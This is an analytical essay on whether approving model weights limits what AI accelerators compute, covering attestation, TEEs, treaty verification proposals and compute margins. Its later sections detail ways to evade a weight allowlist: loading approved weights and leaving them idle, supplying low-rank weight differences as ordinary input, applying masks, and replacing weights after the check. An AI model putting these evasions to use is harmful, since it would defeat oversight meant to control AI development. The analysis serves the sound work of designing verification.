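# Whether approving model weights constrains what an AI chip computes

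## How an accelerator runs a model, and what a weight check looks at

A weight allowlist is a proposed control on AI hardware. A regulator, or the parties to a treaty, would keep a list of approved AI models, and the chips covered by the scheme would run only those models. The list would identify each model by its weights, the numbers that a neural network learned in training, which a computer stores as large arrays in memory. Where the parties distrust each other, the owner of the chips (the prover) would also have to show an outside party (the verifier) that the chips follow this rule.

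Weights are an obvious thing to approve because they are expensive to produce, testers can probe a model for dangerous abilities before its release, and anyone can check whether two copies match. But weights are data, and what the chip does with them depends on the programs that read them. The value of a weight check therefore depends on how those programs use the weights and on who supplies the programs.

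An accelerator is a chip built for large parallel arithmetic. The most common kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that an ordinary processor (CPU) handles arbitrary code and unpredictable instructions, whereas a GPU performs the same few operations very fast on many numbers at once. A GPU is still a programmable computer, unlike a chip with one model's weights fixed in its metal. Gloria Z thinks such a chip is possible in theory but far too rigid for an industry that changes its models so often.

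### One request, from file to answer

Suppose a company runs an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download, on a server with several GPUs. A user sends the model a question.

The model arrives as a weight file. With 70 billion weights at two bytes each, the file takes up 140 gigabytes. In the usual formats, it holds named arrays of numbers and their shapes, but no instructions. The model's developer supplies the weight file along with a small configuration file, which gives the number of layers, their width and similar facts.

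A program on the server's CPU, the runtime, opens these files. Gloria Z calls it the inference engine and gives vLLM and llama.cpp as examples. The runtime copies the arrays into the GPUs' memory, splits the user's text into tokens (numbered word fragments), and then works through a long list of operations, such as multiplying by an array or rescaling the result. This list, with the data that each operation reads and writes, is the computation graph. The runtime's code builds the graph using some information from the configuration file, and the weights do not contain it. Most of the popular runtimes are open source, and operators change them freely, usually to make the model cheaper to serve.

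The runtime reaches the GPU through the driver, which is software from the chip maker. Each request to the driver is for a basic operation, such as reserving a given amount of memory, copying bytes to a given address, or loading a small program and starting it with given addresses as inputs. Nothing in a copy request marks the bytes as weights, and a request to copy a week of weather readings has the same form.

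Those small programs, called kernels (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), do the arithmetic. A kernel for multiplying matrices takes three memory addresses and the matrices' sizes, reads a matrix from each of two addresses, and writes the product to the third. When the model answers the user, one input address points to weights and the other to values that earlier kernels computed from the question. Given other addresses, the same kernel can perform a step in a training run or in a simulation of airflow over a wing. Chip makers supply libraries of kernels, runtime developers write more, and operators with enough engineers write their own.

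Underneath all this, small management processors inside the GPU run firmware, which handles start-up, power and the like. The chip maker supplies it.

As the kernels process the question, they also fill the KV cache, which stores intermediate values that the model uses to access earlier context. The cache grows with each token, while the weights do not change. After the last layer, the GPU holds a score for every possible next token. The runtime picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the graph again, so a 500-token answer takes roughly 500 passes.

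### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and with a good function nobody can find two files with the same hash. A list of hashes can therefore serve as a list of approved files, with each model taking up only a few dozen bytes.

A digital signature also uses the file's hash, along with a pair of keys. The signer uses a secret private key to compute the signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. This suits an allowlist that will grow, because a chip that stores one public key can accept a model the authority signs years later, whereas a chip that stores hashes needs an updated list for each new model. A hash check establishes which bytes are in the file and a signature check establishes who approved them, but neither establishes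 what a program will do with them.

Under secure boot, a stage of a machine's startup software checks the signature on the next stage before handing over control. Gloria Z gives the usual order on a CPU as code in read-only memory, firmware, a bootloader, the operating-system kernel, and then applications.

NVIDIA's recent GPUs do something similar internally. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the boot sequence of the Hopper and Blackwell generations. A dedicated security processor starts by itself from read-only memory. The driver then sends it the location of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which authenticates and launches the GPU's main management firmware. The preceding generation, Ampere, also verified firmware after each reset,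 through a less direct process that the kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes.

Measured boot blocks nothing. It keeps a record. As each stage loads, the hardware hashes it (that hash is a measurement) and folds the result into a protected register:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the stage just loaded)

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choosing. The final value therefore depends on every stage and on their order. A machine that loaded an altered bootloader cannot later produce the value that the genuine one would have given.

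Remote attestation gives someone far away grounds to trust that record. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The hardware returns its measurements and the nonce, signed with a key that traces back through certificates to the chip's manufacturer. The verifier checks the certificates, checks that the nonce is the one it just sent so that an old reply can't be reused, and compares the measurements with the values that approved software should give. How much this reveals depends on which parts of the system the hardware measured. For a GPU, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists fields about the driver, the video BIOS and whether secure boot is on. AI policy writing also uses "attestation" more loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies the term to assurances about a model's fairness or robustness, which boot registers don't contain.

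A trusted execution environment (TEE) combines attestation with isolation. The hardware blocks access to an area of memory, or encrypts it, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read its contents. Current products can protect a whole virtual machine this way and extend the protection to a GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the steps for NVIDIA's version. The owner switches on confidential mode, the GPU boots its signed firmware, the driver and firmware agree on encryption keys, and attestation takes place. The user's programs may run on the GPU only after these steps are complete.

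Companies built this technology mainly so that customers could rent computers from people they do not trust. The customer picks the code, and the TEE keeps the computer's owner from interfering. Having a regulator pick the code is quite a different use. Gloria Z makes the related point that attestation can prove an online service runs a particular program unaltered, but that program may still store every user's data forever, so somebody has to read it.

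### Where the signature requirement stops

Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the GPU executes only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. But they describe the operating system checking drivers' signatures during a secure boot, so the host machine performs that check, not the GPU.

Kernels are different because the basic function for loading them has no documented signature check. NVIDIA's *Module Management* describes this function in the edition for version 12.2.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. An application gives the function the name of a file containing its own kernels. The file can hold machine code from NVIDIA's compiler or PTX, an intermediate language that the driver translates for the particular chip. The documentation expressly allows handwritten PTX. The listed reasons for failure include invalid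 PTX, a file with no code for the GPU, and insufficient memory, but not a missing signature. The function also has no parameter for supplying a signature.

This openness lets the same program work on a wide range of GPUs because, as NVIDIA tells developers, PTX can be translated while the application is running. This also means the exact instructions a GPU executes may not exist until moments before it executes them. Anyone who wanted kernels to be signed would have to decide whether to sign the PTX, the finished machine code, or the translator as well.

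AMD's platform has the same arrangement. AMD's *Porting CUDA driver API* recommends its loading functions for, among other things, new programming languages that generate and launch their own GPU code. NVIDIA's confidential mode does not tighten the rule either. Nertney and Mandakolathur list as a goal that users' existing code and kernels should work without changes.

| Layer | Program or data | Usual supplier | Does the GPU require a signature today? |
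|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | Program | Chip maker | Yes |
| Driver | Program | Chip maker | No; the host's operating system may |
| Runtime | Program | Open-source project or operator | No |
| Kernels | Program | Chip maker, runtime authors or operator | No |
| Weights | Data | Model developer | No |
| Prompt | Data | User | No |
| KV cache | Data | Kernels, during the run | No |

So a weight allowlist would add a signature check to the fifth row but leave the two rows above it, which hold the programs that use the weights, unchecked.

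### Proposals for chips that accept only approved models

A 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes that a GPU should not load a model's tensors (its arrays of weights) unless the model has a certificate of compliance with some safety standard. The proposal is aimed at open-weight models that are nearly strong enough to carry out large cyberattacks by themselves. A company that serves a closed model can filter requests and watch for misuse, but nobody can do that once a developer has published the weights. The post puts the check on the GPU because powerful models will still need GPUs to run.

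The post compares this to HTTPS, the system of certificates behind the padlock in a web browser. A web certificate ties an encryption key to a domain name, so a visitor can tell that the connection leads to the named site, but not what the site does with a credit card number. A certificate on weights would similarly only identify the model.

The author concedes that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and proposes checking its integrity instead. GPUs would accept the versions that developers originally released and reject variants that someone had fine-tuned, that is, trained further, for malicious ends. The rule might cover only models above some level of danger, to spare researchers and hobbyists. The author suggests putting the check in CUDA, because NVIDIA's software is closed and new GPUs tend to work only with recent versions of it.

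One commenter would rather have the check in the chip itself, and points to Apple's processors, which block software without an approved signature. The post's author replies with a link to a proof of concept based on AMD's TEE for virtual machines, and regards economic incentives and industry agreement as the bigger unknowns. Apple's check is a well-tested precedent, but it applies to signed programs rather than signed tensors, and neither of them discusses that difference.

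Researchers had already built a device that runs only approved neural networks, for commercial reasons. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepAttest*, wanted to let a hardware maker sell a device that would work only with networks bought from that maker. Their method hides a fingerprint in the weights. Each device gets a secret string of bits. The maker turns the bits into plus and minus signs, uses those signs to add up a set of secret vectors, and so obtains the device's fingerprint *f*. It then trains the network a little further with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

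L = L₀ + γ · MSE(f − Xw)

Here L₀ is the network's ordinary loss, w is an averaged version of the weights in a chosen layer, X is a secret matrix, and MSE is the mean squared error. The extra term pushes the weights towards values from which the fingerprint can be recovered using X, and γ sets how strongly. Many settings of a large network's weights work about equally well, so training can find one that also contains the fingerprint. Adding the fingerprint to VGG16, an image classifier, changed its accuracy from 91.20% to 91.23%.

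The device starts a check whenever it receives a request to run a network, and repeats the check during operation, either at timed intervals or when the operating system reports a change in the relevant memory. The TEE copies in the marked weights, recovers the bits and compares them with its stored copy. If any bit differs, the network stops.

With one check per 100 images, Chen and colleagues measured an average delay of 7.2% on an Intel CPU and 4.4% on a GPU, with 4.1% and 1.2% more energy use. The GPU's TEE was simulated, since no GPU had a real one at the time. Running the entire network inside the CPU's TEE, by comparison, made it about 12 times slower. *DeepAttest* adds little overhead because it inspects only some 10 to 13% of the weights, and only occasionally, so it can miss some changes. With a tenth of the weights marked, the design aimed to give an attacker who overwrites more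 than 4% of the memory blocks at random at most a one-in-ten chance of going undetected. Smaller changes are more likely to go undetected.

These were small networks, the largest under 300 megabytes. *AttestLLM* (2025) applies the approach to language models with billions of weights. Every so many tokens, it picks a few layers at random and checks their watermarks. For example, if a model has 32 layers and each round checks four, a single altered layer has a seven in eight chance of escaping one round, but only about a 7% chance of escaping twenty in a row.

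Chen and colleagues describe their method throughout as attesting a "DNN program" (DNN stands for deep neural network), but their TEE reads the weights. They say the method is separate from techniques for verifying that a network executed correctly. Checking weights may be enough for a seller protecting a product line, because a customer who wants to run a rival's network on the device has to load its weights somewhere, and the designers expected that to be where the TEE would read them.

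Proposals for verifying treaties assume more hostile parties, and they cover more than weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, catalogue methods that rival states might use to check on each other. Under "workload approval", a verifier approves each job in advance, and the chip works only when it receives a valid signature for that job. They add that the verifier may find this hard without substantial access to the prover's algorithms, which suggests that approval would require looking at code. Under "software and firmware restrictions", the chip can perform only approved functions. Their examples include a ban on training across more than 16 GPUs and a rule that permits training only on models that an international authority has approved.

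These proposals would behave quite differently, though all could be described as letting the chip run only what the authority allows. The forum's certificate would stop a fine-tuned copy of a listed model from loading. The 16-GPU rule would let that copy run but would stop a large training job, which the certificate might not affect. Workload approval could catch both if the signature covers the code and inputs as well as the weights. Under another proposal in the catalogue, the authority would issue the GPU code itself, for jobs as specific as running one named model on one type of server. To prove that a deployed model is the one that evaluators tested, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a TEE hash the weights and inference code together.

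If the simplest of these schemes works perfectly, nobody forges a certificate or breaks the hash function, and every set of weights that a runtime presents to the chip as a model is on the list. The operator still chooses the runtime, writes or downloads the kernels, decides the order in which they run and the addresses they read, and supplies whatever else goes into memory. Unapproved computation here means any work on the chip that the authority did not permit, whatever weights are loaded at the time. If the authority approves only the weights, what can the chip still compute?

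## Deciding what the approval must guarantee

How much that matters depends on what the approval has to guarantee. A scheme might need to prove any of four claims, which are easy to run together:

- An approved model produced this output.
- This machine ran only approved models.
- No training took place on this machine.
- Unapproved computation on these chips stayed below a stated amount.

A machine can satisfy one of these guarantees and fail another. If a server answers one question with an approved model and the next with an unlisted one, the first answer is still genuine. If it simulates airflow over a wing all night, it has trained nothing and run no unlisted model, but none of that work was approved.

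Gloria Z gives the example of a company that declares it uses its 10,000-GPU data centre only for inference (running finished models) with a particular set of models. In each log entry, the company records that a server used model M to produce outputs Y from data X at a certain time, with hashes standing in for the raw data. An inspector must check the log's accuracy (the server did what the company recorded), its policy-adherence (M is a permitted model and the required safeguards ran) and its completeness. Checking completeness means establishing an upper limit on the computing left out of the log, whether on undeclared chips or on known GPUs that spend part of their time on other work.

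A hash of the weights identifies M, so it helps with accuracy and policy-adherence. It does not help with completeness, because work that is never logged has no entry to hold the hash. Every claim except the one about a single output depends on completeness, because the other three state that something did not happen, or happened very little.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in nearly the same way. It concludes that a scheme's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because an operator with something to hide will target the weakest check. A flawless hash check therefore can't make up for an incomplete log.

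### What a weight check can support

The claim about a single output matters most to customers, who ask for a model by name and get text back. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that nothing in that exchange proves the named model produced the text. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller or more heavily compressed model. In an earlier test that the paper cites, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights.

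A weight check on the server would catch a provider who loads the wrong file by mistake. But it doesn't show that the approved weights produced the text the customer receives, since a program can load them and then send something else. To check the text, a verifier can rerun the request on its own copy of the approved weights and compare the results. Exact comparison is unreliable. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which one model, given the same input 1,000 times by the same software, produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always picked the most likely token. The paper's own method tolerates this variation, and it distinguished a copy compressed to four bits per weight from the specified model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Other methods feed the finished text back through the model and compare internal values. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight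 Exfiltration* (2025), these confirm only that the text is consistent with the model, not that the model generated it. An allowlist is useful for all these methods because the two sides need to agree on which weights to rerun.

An AI chip can't currently recognise a model, so it can't prove that a machine ran only approved ones. Even a perfect weight check therefore covers only the files that the runtime presents as models. Attestation has a similar gap. Gloria Z notes that an auditor may verify one protected virtual machine while the software that manages the server starts a second one with a different model. The two are isolated from each other, so the first can't report on the second.

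A weight check at loading time would miss training, because it runs before training changes the weights. Training from scratch starts from random numbers, which a program can generate on the chip, and fine-tuning can start from an approved file. Repeating the check later, as *DeepAttest* does, would detect training that had overwritten the approved arrays, but not the training of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed.

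Researchers who try to detect training mostly look at how the hardware behaves, not at the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, sorted GPU jobs into training, inference and non-AI work with 98.2% accuracy, using only readings that the GPU already provides. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to a GPU's power supply and compared a detector that had learned to recognise training from examples with one that had learned only what the declared work looks like. When the GPU was running arithmetic unrelated to AI, the training detector raised no alarm and the other was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Both were right, because the work was undeclared but wasn't training. The detector of undeclared work also flagged a training run that discarded every weight update, so a correct alarm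 doesn't establish that a newly trained model exists.

A weight check doesn't measure the amount of unapproved computation. An airflow simulation, for example, loads no weights, so the check has nothing to examine.

### Evidence afterwards, or a chip that refuses

A scheme can collect evidence of what ran, as measured boot does, or prevent anything unapproved from running, as secure boot does. Baker and colleagues describe both options for whole workloads. A chip could sign certificates stating which model, code and data produced a result, or it could be "compliance-locked", meaning unable to run workloads that break the rules.

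Errors are easier to tolerate when the approval only provides evidence than when it acts as a lock. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. A lock that wrongly refuses to run a model takes a paying customer's service offline. A lock also gives power to whoever controls the approvals, and Baker and colleagues worry that this power could be used against a rival. They suggest a compromise: a small set of the prover's own chips issues the licences, and the verifier watches all communication with those chips. The verifier would then know about every licence but could not withhold one.

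But evidence can come too late. Gloria Z observes that a model is trivial to copy or carry across a border, so proof that someone trained a forbidden model last month does not get it back. Evidence has to deter people from training the model or arrive while the job is still running, which is plausible for a training run that takes months. A lock would also keep working on chips that inspectors never found. Because no inspector would examine those chips, the lock has to be tamper-proof, whereas for certificates it may be enough that tampering leaves traces an inspector can see.

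### Who might cheat

A careless company wants to comply but fails through neglect. Gloria Z gives examples: nobody installs the updates, nobody acts on a revoked key, or somebody replaces a hash computation with an empty check. An ordinary weight check in the runtime is useful here because the likely failure is loading the wrong version of a model, and nobody is trying to fool the check.

A dishonest operator has a commercial motive, such as saving money by running a cheaper model, and controls all the software on the machine. The check therefore has to run where that software can't alter it, such as in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

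A state that secretly breaks a treaty, by contrast, may have the chips in its own buildings before any inspector arrives, influence over the companies that make them, and help from an intelligence service. Anyone who can use a manufacturer's certification keys can, in principle, produce a valid attestation report for software that never ran, without having the chip. Baker and colleagues note several cases in which even individual researchers on small budgets got around the hardware security of leading companies.

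For domestic rules with cooperative providers, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommends using the counters that chips already have. For international verification, it recommends separate, enclosed processors. A regulator who tests a weight check on willing companies learns little about how reliable it would be under a treaty.

### How much unapproved computation is too much

No accounting is exact, so a limit on unapproved computation needs a margin. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula for a job's total:

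compute = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the job achieves.

Gloria Z asks what happens if 1% of the 10,000 GPUs are unaccounted for. Each GPU has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the 100 missing GPUs could do 10^17 FLOP/s together. At full utilisation, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days (she rounds this to about 100). At a more realistic 40%, they would take 289 days.

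She takes the figure of 10^24 from a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Runs below 10^22 would need neither approval nor monitoring. The treaty would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP.

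So a 1% margin is too generous for this treaty. To keep a year of hidden work at this one site below 10^24 FLOP, even at full utilisation, the margin would have to be about 0.3%, and a site with 100,000 GPUs would need 0.03%. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the margin would also have to shrink over time. Measuring even to 1% is hard. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a verifier with a power meter could not rule out hidden work of up to 5.9% of a GPU's capacity, even under a series of favourable assumptions.

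Now take a much smaller job. Someone wants to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model (one with 70 billion weights) on 10 million tokens of text, perhaps to remove its safety training. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to run the model and four to work out how the weights should change:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP

This is close to an upper limit, since training only an adapter skips part of the computation. One H100, a common data-centre GPU, would need about three hours at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 40% of its peak. The weights would not fit in its 80 gigabytes of memory, so the operator would probably use a server with eight H100s and finish in about 22 minutes.

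Running a model takes even less compute, at about two operations per weight per token. A 500-token answer from the same model takes 7 × 10^13 FLOP, plus the compute needed to read the question. The table shows how long each job would occupy the hundred missing GPUs at 40% utilisation.

| Job or limit | FLOP | Time on 100 GPUs | Number that fit into 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 500-token answer | 7 × 10^13 | 0.002 seconds | 14 billion |
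| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4 × 10^18 | under 2 minutes | 240,000 |
| Draft treaty's approval threshold | 10^22 | 3 days | 100 |
| Draft treaty's ceiling for existing models | 10^23 | 29 days | 10 |
| Draft treaty's ceiling for new models | 10^24 | 289 days | 1 |

The times for single answers are optimistic because generating text one token at a time uses a GPU inefficiently, but the gaps are so large that this hardly matters. A margin just tight enough to stop the largest run is about 240,000 times too loose to stop one fine-tuning job. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a ceiling on training, between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^27 raises the factor to 240 million.

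The same gap affects how much a verifier has to inspect. Suppose it inspects one GPU-hour in every thousand, chosen at random, and always recognises forbidden work when it sees it. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, so the verifier would expect to catch it about 700 times. The fine-tuning job takes three GPU-hours, so the chance of detecting it is about 0.3%. To raise that chance to 95%, the verifier would have to inspect nearly two-thirds of the data centre's GPU-hours. Baker and colleagues say more generally that small violations are hard to tell from noise using methods based on sampling and approximation.

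They limit their study to thousands of chips working for months, and count this partly as an advantage, since finer checks would intrude on ordinary computing. They also concede that a frontier model may not need to run at scale to be dangerous. For a treaty against large training runs, the later checks on kernels, runtimes and inputs can each miss a good deal, provided that they don't keep missing the same run for months. The forum proposal to block maliciously fine-tuned models needs stricter checks, because one three-hour job can produce such a model. So does the claim that a machine ran only approved models, because a single answer from an unlisted model falsifies it. Checks for these purposes have to hold for practically every program, launch and input.

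They also have to cover practically every chip. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that monitoring what people use models for gives high confidence only if it reaches virtually all the relevant clusters, because inference needs so few chips. The draft treaty deliberately leaves out clusters of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s could finish the fine-tuning job in about 11 minutes.

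## Checking the weights alone

At least one company, Tinfoil, already checks weights in a commercial service. It runs AI models for customers inside trusted execution environments, and its tool Modelwrap lets customers confirm which weights a server loads (Tinfoil, 2026). Modelwrap is carefully engineered, so its remaining gaps are a fair guide to the limits of any weight check.

Attestation covers only what a machine loads at launch, and the weights come from disk later. Modelwrap therefore splits the weight files into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes groups of those hashes, repeating this until a single 32-byte root hash represents the whole model, even one of 140 gigabytes. The operating-system kernel receives the root hash as a start-up setting. The hardware measures those settings, so the attestation report covers the root hash too. Whenever the runtime reads a block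 from disk, the kernel checks it against the root hash and returns an error if even one bit is wrong.

The hashes add about 0.8% to the size of the files, and loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the check does not run again and the model runs at full speed.

What the GPU then computes depends on more than the weights. Any result has the form

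y = P(W, c, x)

where P is the programs that run (the runtime and its kernels), W is the weights, c is the settings, x is everything else that enters memory, and y is the result. Tinfoil attests its own software along with the root hash. A weight allowlist fixes only W and leaves the rest to the operator.

### Approved weights can sit idle

A program can load the approved weights, pass the check and then spend the rest of the day simulating airflow without using the weights at all. Gloria Z makes the same point about attested software, whose presence on a machine does not guarantee that it runs. Memory does little to prevent this. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so an approved model of 140 gigabytes leaves 500 for other work, enough for three more models of the same size.

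An auditor could at least test whether a GPU holds the weights. Gloria Z suggests demanding a calculation on a chosen part of them, with a deadline the GPU could not meet if it had to fetch that part from elsewhere. But passing this test does not show what the GPU does between tests.

### One weight file, many functions

A program that uses the approved weights can still compute something other than the approved model. The runtime builds the computation graph, and if it skips half the layers, it computes a different function from the same file. Tinfoil mentions a more ordinary case, a provider that shortens the context window when traffic is heavy. A hash of the weights would not reveal this. Modelwrap includes the model's configuration files under the same root hash, which helps, but the runtime still has to follow them.

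Research on random networks shows how much a model's computation can change while its weights stay fixed. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) took an image classifier with random weights and, without changing them, searched for a set of connections to keep. The network with only those connections matched the accuracy of ResNet-34, a standard classifier with trained weights. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) applied the same approach to translation in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*. They used one random matrix for all the layers and gave each layer its own mask, a list of which connections to keep. With a pretrained embedding layer (the table that turns tokens into numbers), the masked network reached 98% of a small trained model's score on one benchmark and 92% of a larger one's on another.

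*SCoPE* (2026) puts several tasks on one chip by giving each task its own mask over the same weights, so one weight hash would match for every task.

Apart from any pretrained parts, everything these networks learned about the task in training is in the mask. A mask needs one bit per weight, a sixteenth of the space of the weights themselves at two bytes each. The results show that fixing the weights does not determine, even roughly, what function a network computes. These were small networks, though, and the results don't show that masking could turn an approved language model into an arbitrary other one.

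### Weights that arrive as inputs

An operator who wants a particular unapproved model has a more direct way to get it. A matrix multiplication kernel reads its two inputs from two memory addresses, and nothing marks either input as weights. Gloria Z suggests thinking of the model and the user's input as operands of arithmetic operations, which is all they are at the level of a kernel.

Suppose W is a matrix from an approved model and W' is the matrix the operator wants. Let D be the difference between them, D = W' − W. Then for any vector x,

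W'x = (W + D)x = Wx + Dx

The chip multiplies the input x by the approved matrix W, multiplies x by a second matrix D, and adds the two results. D is the unapproved matrix minus W, and the chip receives it as ordinary data. Apart from rounding, the sum is exactly what the unapproved matrix would have given. W does not change, so its hash matches before, during and after the calculation.

The same argument applies to a real model, which has hundreds of such matrices with other operations in between. If the program adds the right Dx at every matrix, each layer outputs what the unapproved model's layer would have output, so the final answer is the unapproved model's answer.

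In general D is as big as W. An operator in that position gains nothing from the subtraction and might as well load W' itself as data and ignore W. But the differences that people want are often much simpler than the matrices themselves. If D has rank r, it equals a product BA, where B is a tall matrix with r columns and A is a wide one with r rows. Take r = 16 and a W of 8192 by 8192:

numbers in W: 8192 × 8192 = 67,108,864

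numbers in B and A: 2 × 8192 × 16 = 262,144

So the operator has to supply only 0.4% as many numbers as W contains. The arithmetic also increases by about 0.4% if the chip first computes Ax, which is 16 numbers, and then multiplies that by B.

This is how ordinary adapters work. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing a model's original weights and training only A and B, because keeping a full copy of a large model for every customer or task costs too much. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a rank-4 adapter on two matrices per layer took up 35 megabytes, while a full fine-tuned copy took up 350 gigabytes. The example above is typical of current practice. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, read the configuration files of 7,051 public adapters and found that the median rank was 16 and that three-quarters of the adapters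 modified all seven large matrices in each layer.

Popular runtimes, including vLLM, load adapters while running, and one copy of the approved weights can serve many adapters at once. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps adapters and the KV cache in a single pool of GPU memory, divided into pages of one vector each. A rank-16 adapter matrix and a cache array for 16 tokens each fill 16 pages. The shared pool is meant to avoid wasting memory, but it also means that an inspector could not tell from a page's size or location whether it holds weights.

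Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, froze a language model with 0.6 billion weights and trained a second model to write small adapters for it from task descriptions. On a test set of small text-processing tasks, the frozen model got 9.8% right from instructions alone and 73.8% with an adapter and reworded instructions. A model with 32 billion weights got 68.7% from instructions alone. A check of the small model's weights would give the same result with or without the adapter.

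Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared adapters with full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. Adapters did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when a dataset held more than the adapter could store. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a score for each attempt, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. One experiment gave the model 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. If each attempt teaches it one bit, it learns 320,000 bits in total, and a rank-1 adapter for that model has enough room for them because it contains about 3 million numbers.

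A weight allowlist is therefore weakest against modified copies of approved models, the main target of the forum proposal. The changes from fine-tuning on 10 million tokens, the job estimated earlier, would probably fit into an adapter. What a much stronger model learned from trillions of tokens would not fit, so an operator would have to load nearly all of that model's weights as "input". The hash check would miss either one, but other checks would have a better chance of detecting hundreds of gigabytes of unexplained input.

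### Memory can change after the check

A server loads an AI model's weights once and then answers requests from memory, so it can still be using them weeks after they were checked. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

Replacing the weights of a running model is routine. In reinforcement learning, one group of GPUs often generates answers while another computes new weights, which must repeatedly be sent to the first group. *When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses generation, overwrites the old arrays in place, and resumes. The update took 335 milliseconds for a model with 30 billion weights. *NCCL M2N* (Kandadi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports an update time of 2.77 seconds for the far larger DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs. Commercial systems also replace weights this way. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical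 Report* (2026), the same inference system serves paying customers and takes part in training, where it receives new weights every two training steps.

Adapters can change in the same way. *PreFT* (2026) writes new adapter weights to the addresses of the old ones, so the GPU can replay a recorded sequence of kernels without re-recording it. Approving that sequence would therefore not reveal the change. Hu and colleagues also describe adding BA into W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. To switch tasks, the runtime subtracts BA and adds a different product. After a merge, the array in memory no longer matches the approved file, but the file on disk still does.

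Outsiders can also make changes. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that an attacker can cut models' accuracy by up to 80% by corrupting data in a GPU's memory.

One remedy is to check the weights again during operation, as *DeepAttest* and *AttestLLM* do. But if a runtime can replace a model in under a second, an unapproved model could run for most of the time between checks made once a minute. Making the weights' memory read-only from the check until the next reset would be better. NVIDIA's GPUs already protect their own firmware this way. Such a chip could not take part in reinforcement learning, but that restriction might suit a scheme that permits only inference. The chip could still compute Wx + Dx, because that doesn't change W.

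### Which bytes to hash

Copies of the weights that people would call the same model can have different hashes, although the argument so far has assumed a single hash. The bytes in a GPU's memory rarely match the published file, even when everyone is honest. A runtime may shard the weights (split them among several GPUs), rearrange them to suit its kernels, or quantise them (store them at lower precision). Xiao and colleagues describe training software that interleaves three of a layer's matrices where inference software groups them differently. The training software may also keep weights at 16 bits while the inference software uses 8, with an extra scale factor for each block of numbers. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer gathers the shards, renames the arrays and restacks 512 sub-networks per layer before the inference engines can load the weights.

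A scheme could hash the published file, as Modelwrap does, and trust the software that converts it. It could instead approve every converted form. A model that comes in three precisions and two layouts, and runs on two, four or eight GPUs, has 18 forms, each with several shards to hash. Trusted software could also put the contents of memory back into a standard order before hashing them. That works for sharding and rearrangement, but not for quantisation, which discards information needed to restore the original bytes.

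Gloria Z warns that a badly specified scheme could let two significantly different models share a hash, without anyone breaking the hash function. Designers might leave the order of the values vague to hide a model's architecture, or check the weights too early in loading to allow for quantisation. To illustrate the first mistake, suppose the hash covers only the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, which fill a two-by-two matrix. A program that fills it row by row gets rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), while one that fills it column by column gets rows (1, 3) and (2, 4). Both programs load the same bytes, so the hash is the same, but multiplying the vector (1, 0) by the matrix gives (1, 3) in the first program and (1, 2) in the second.

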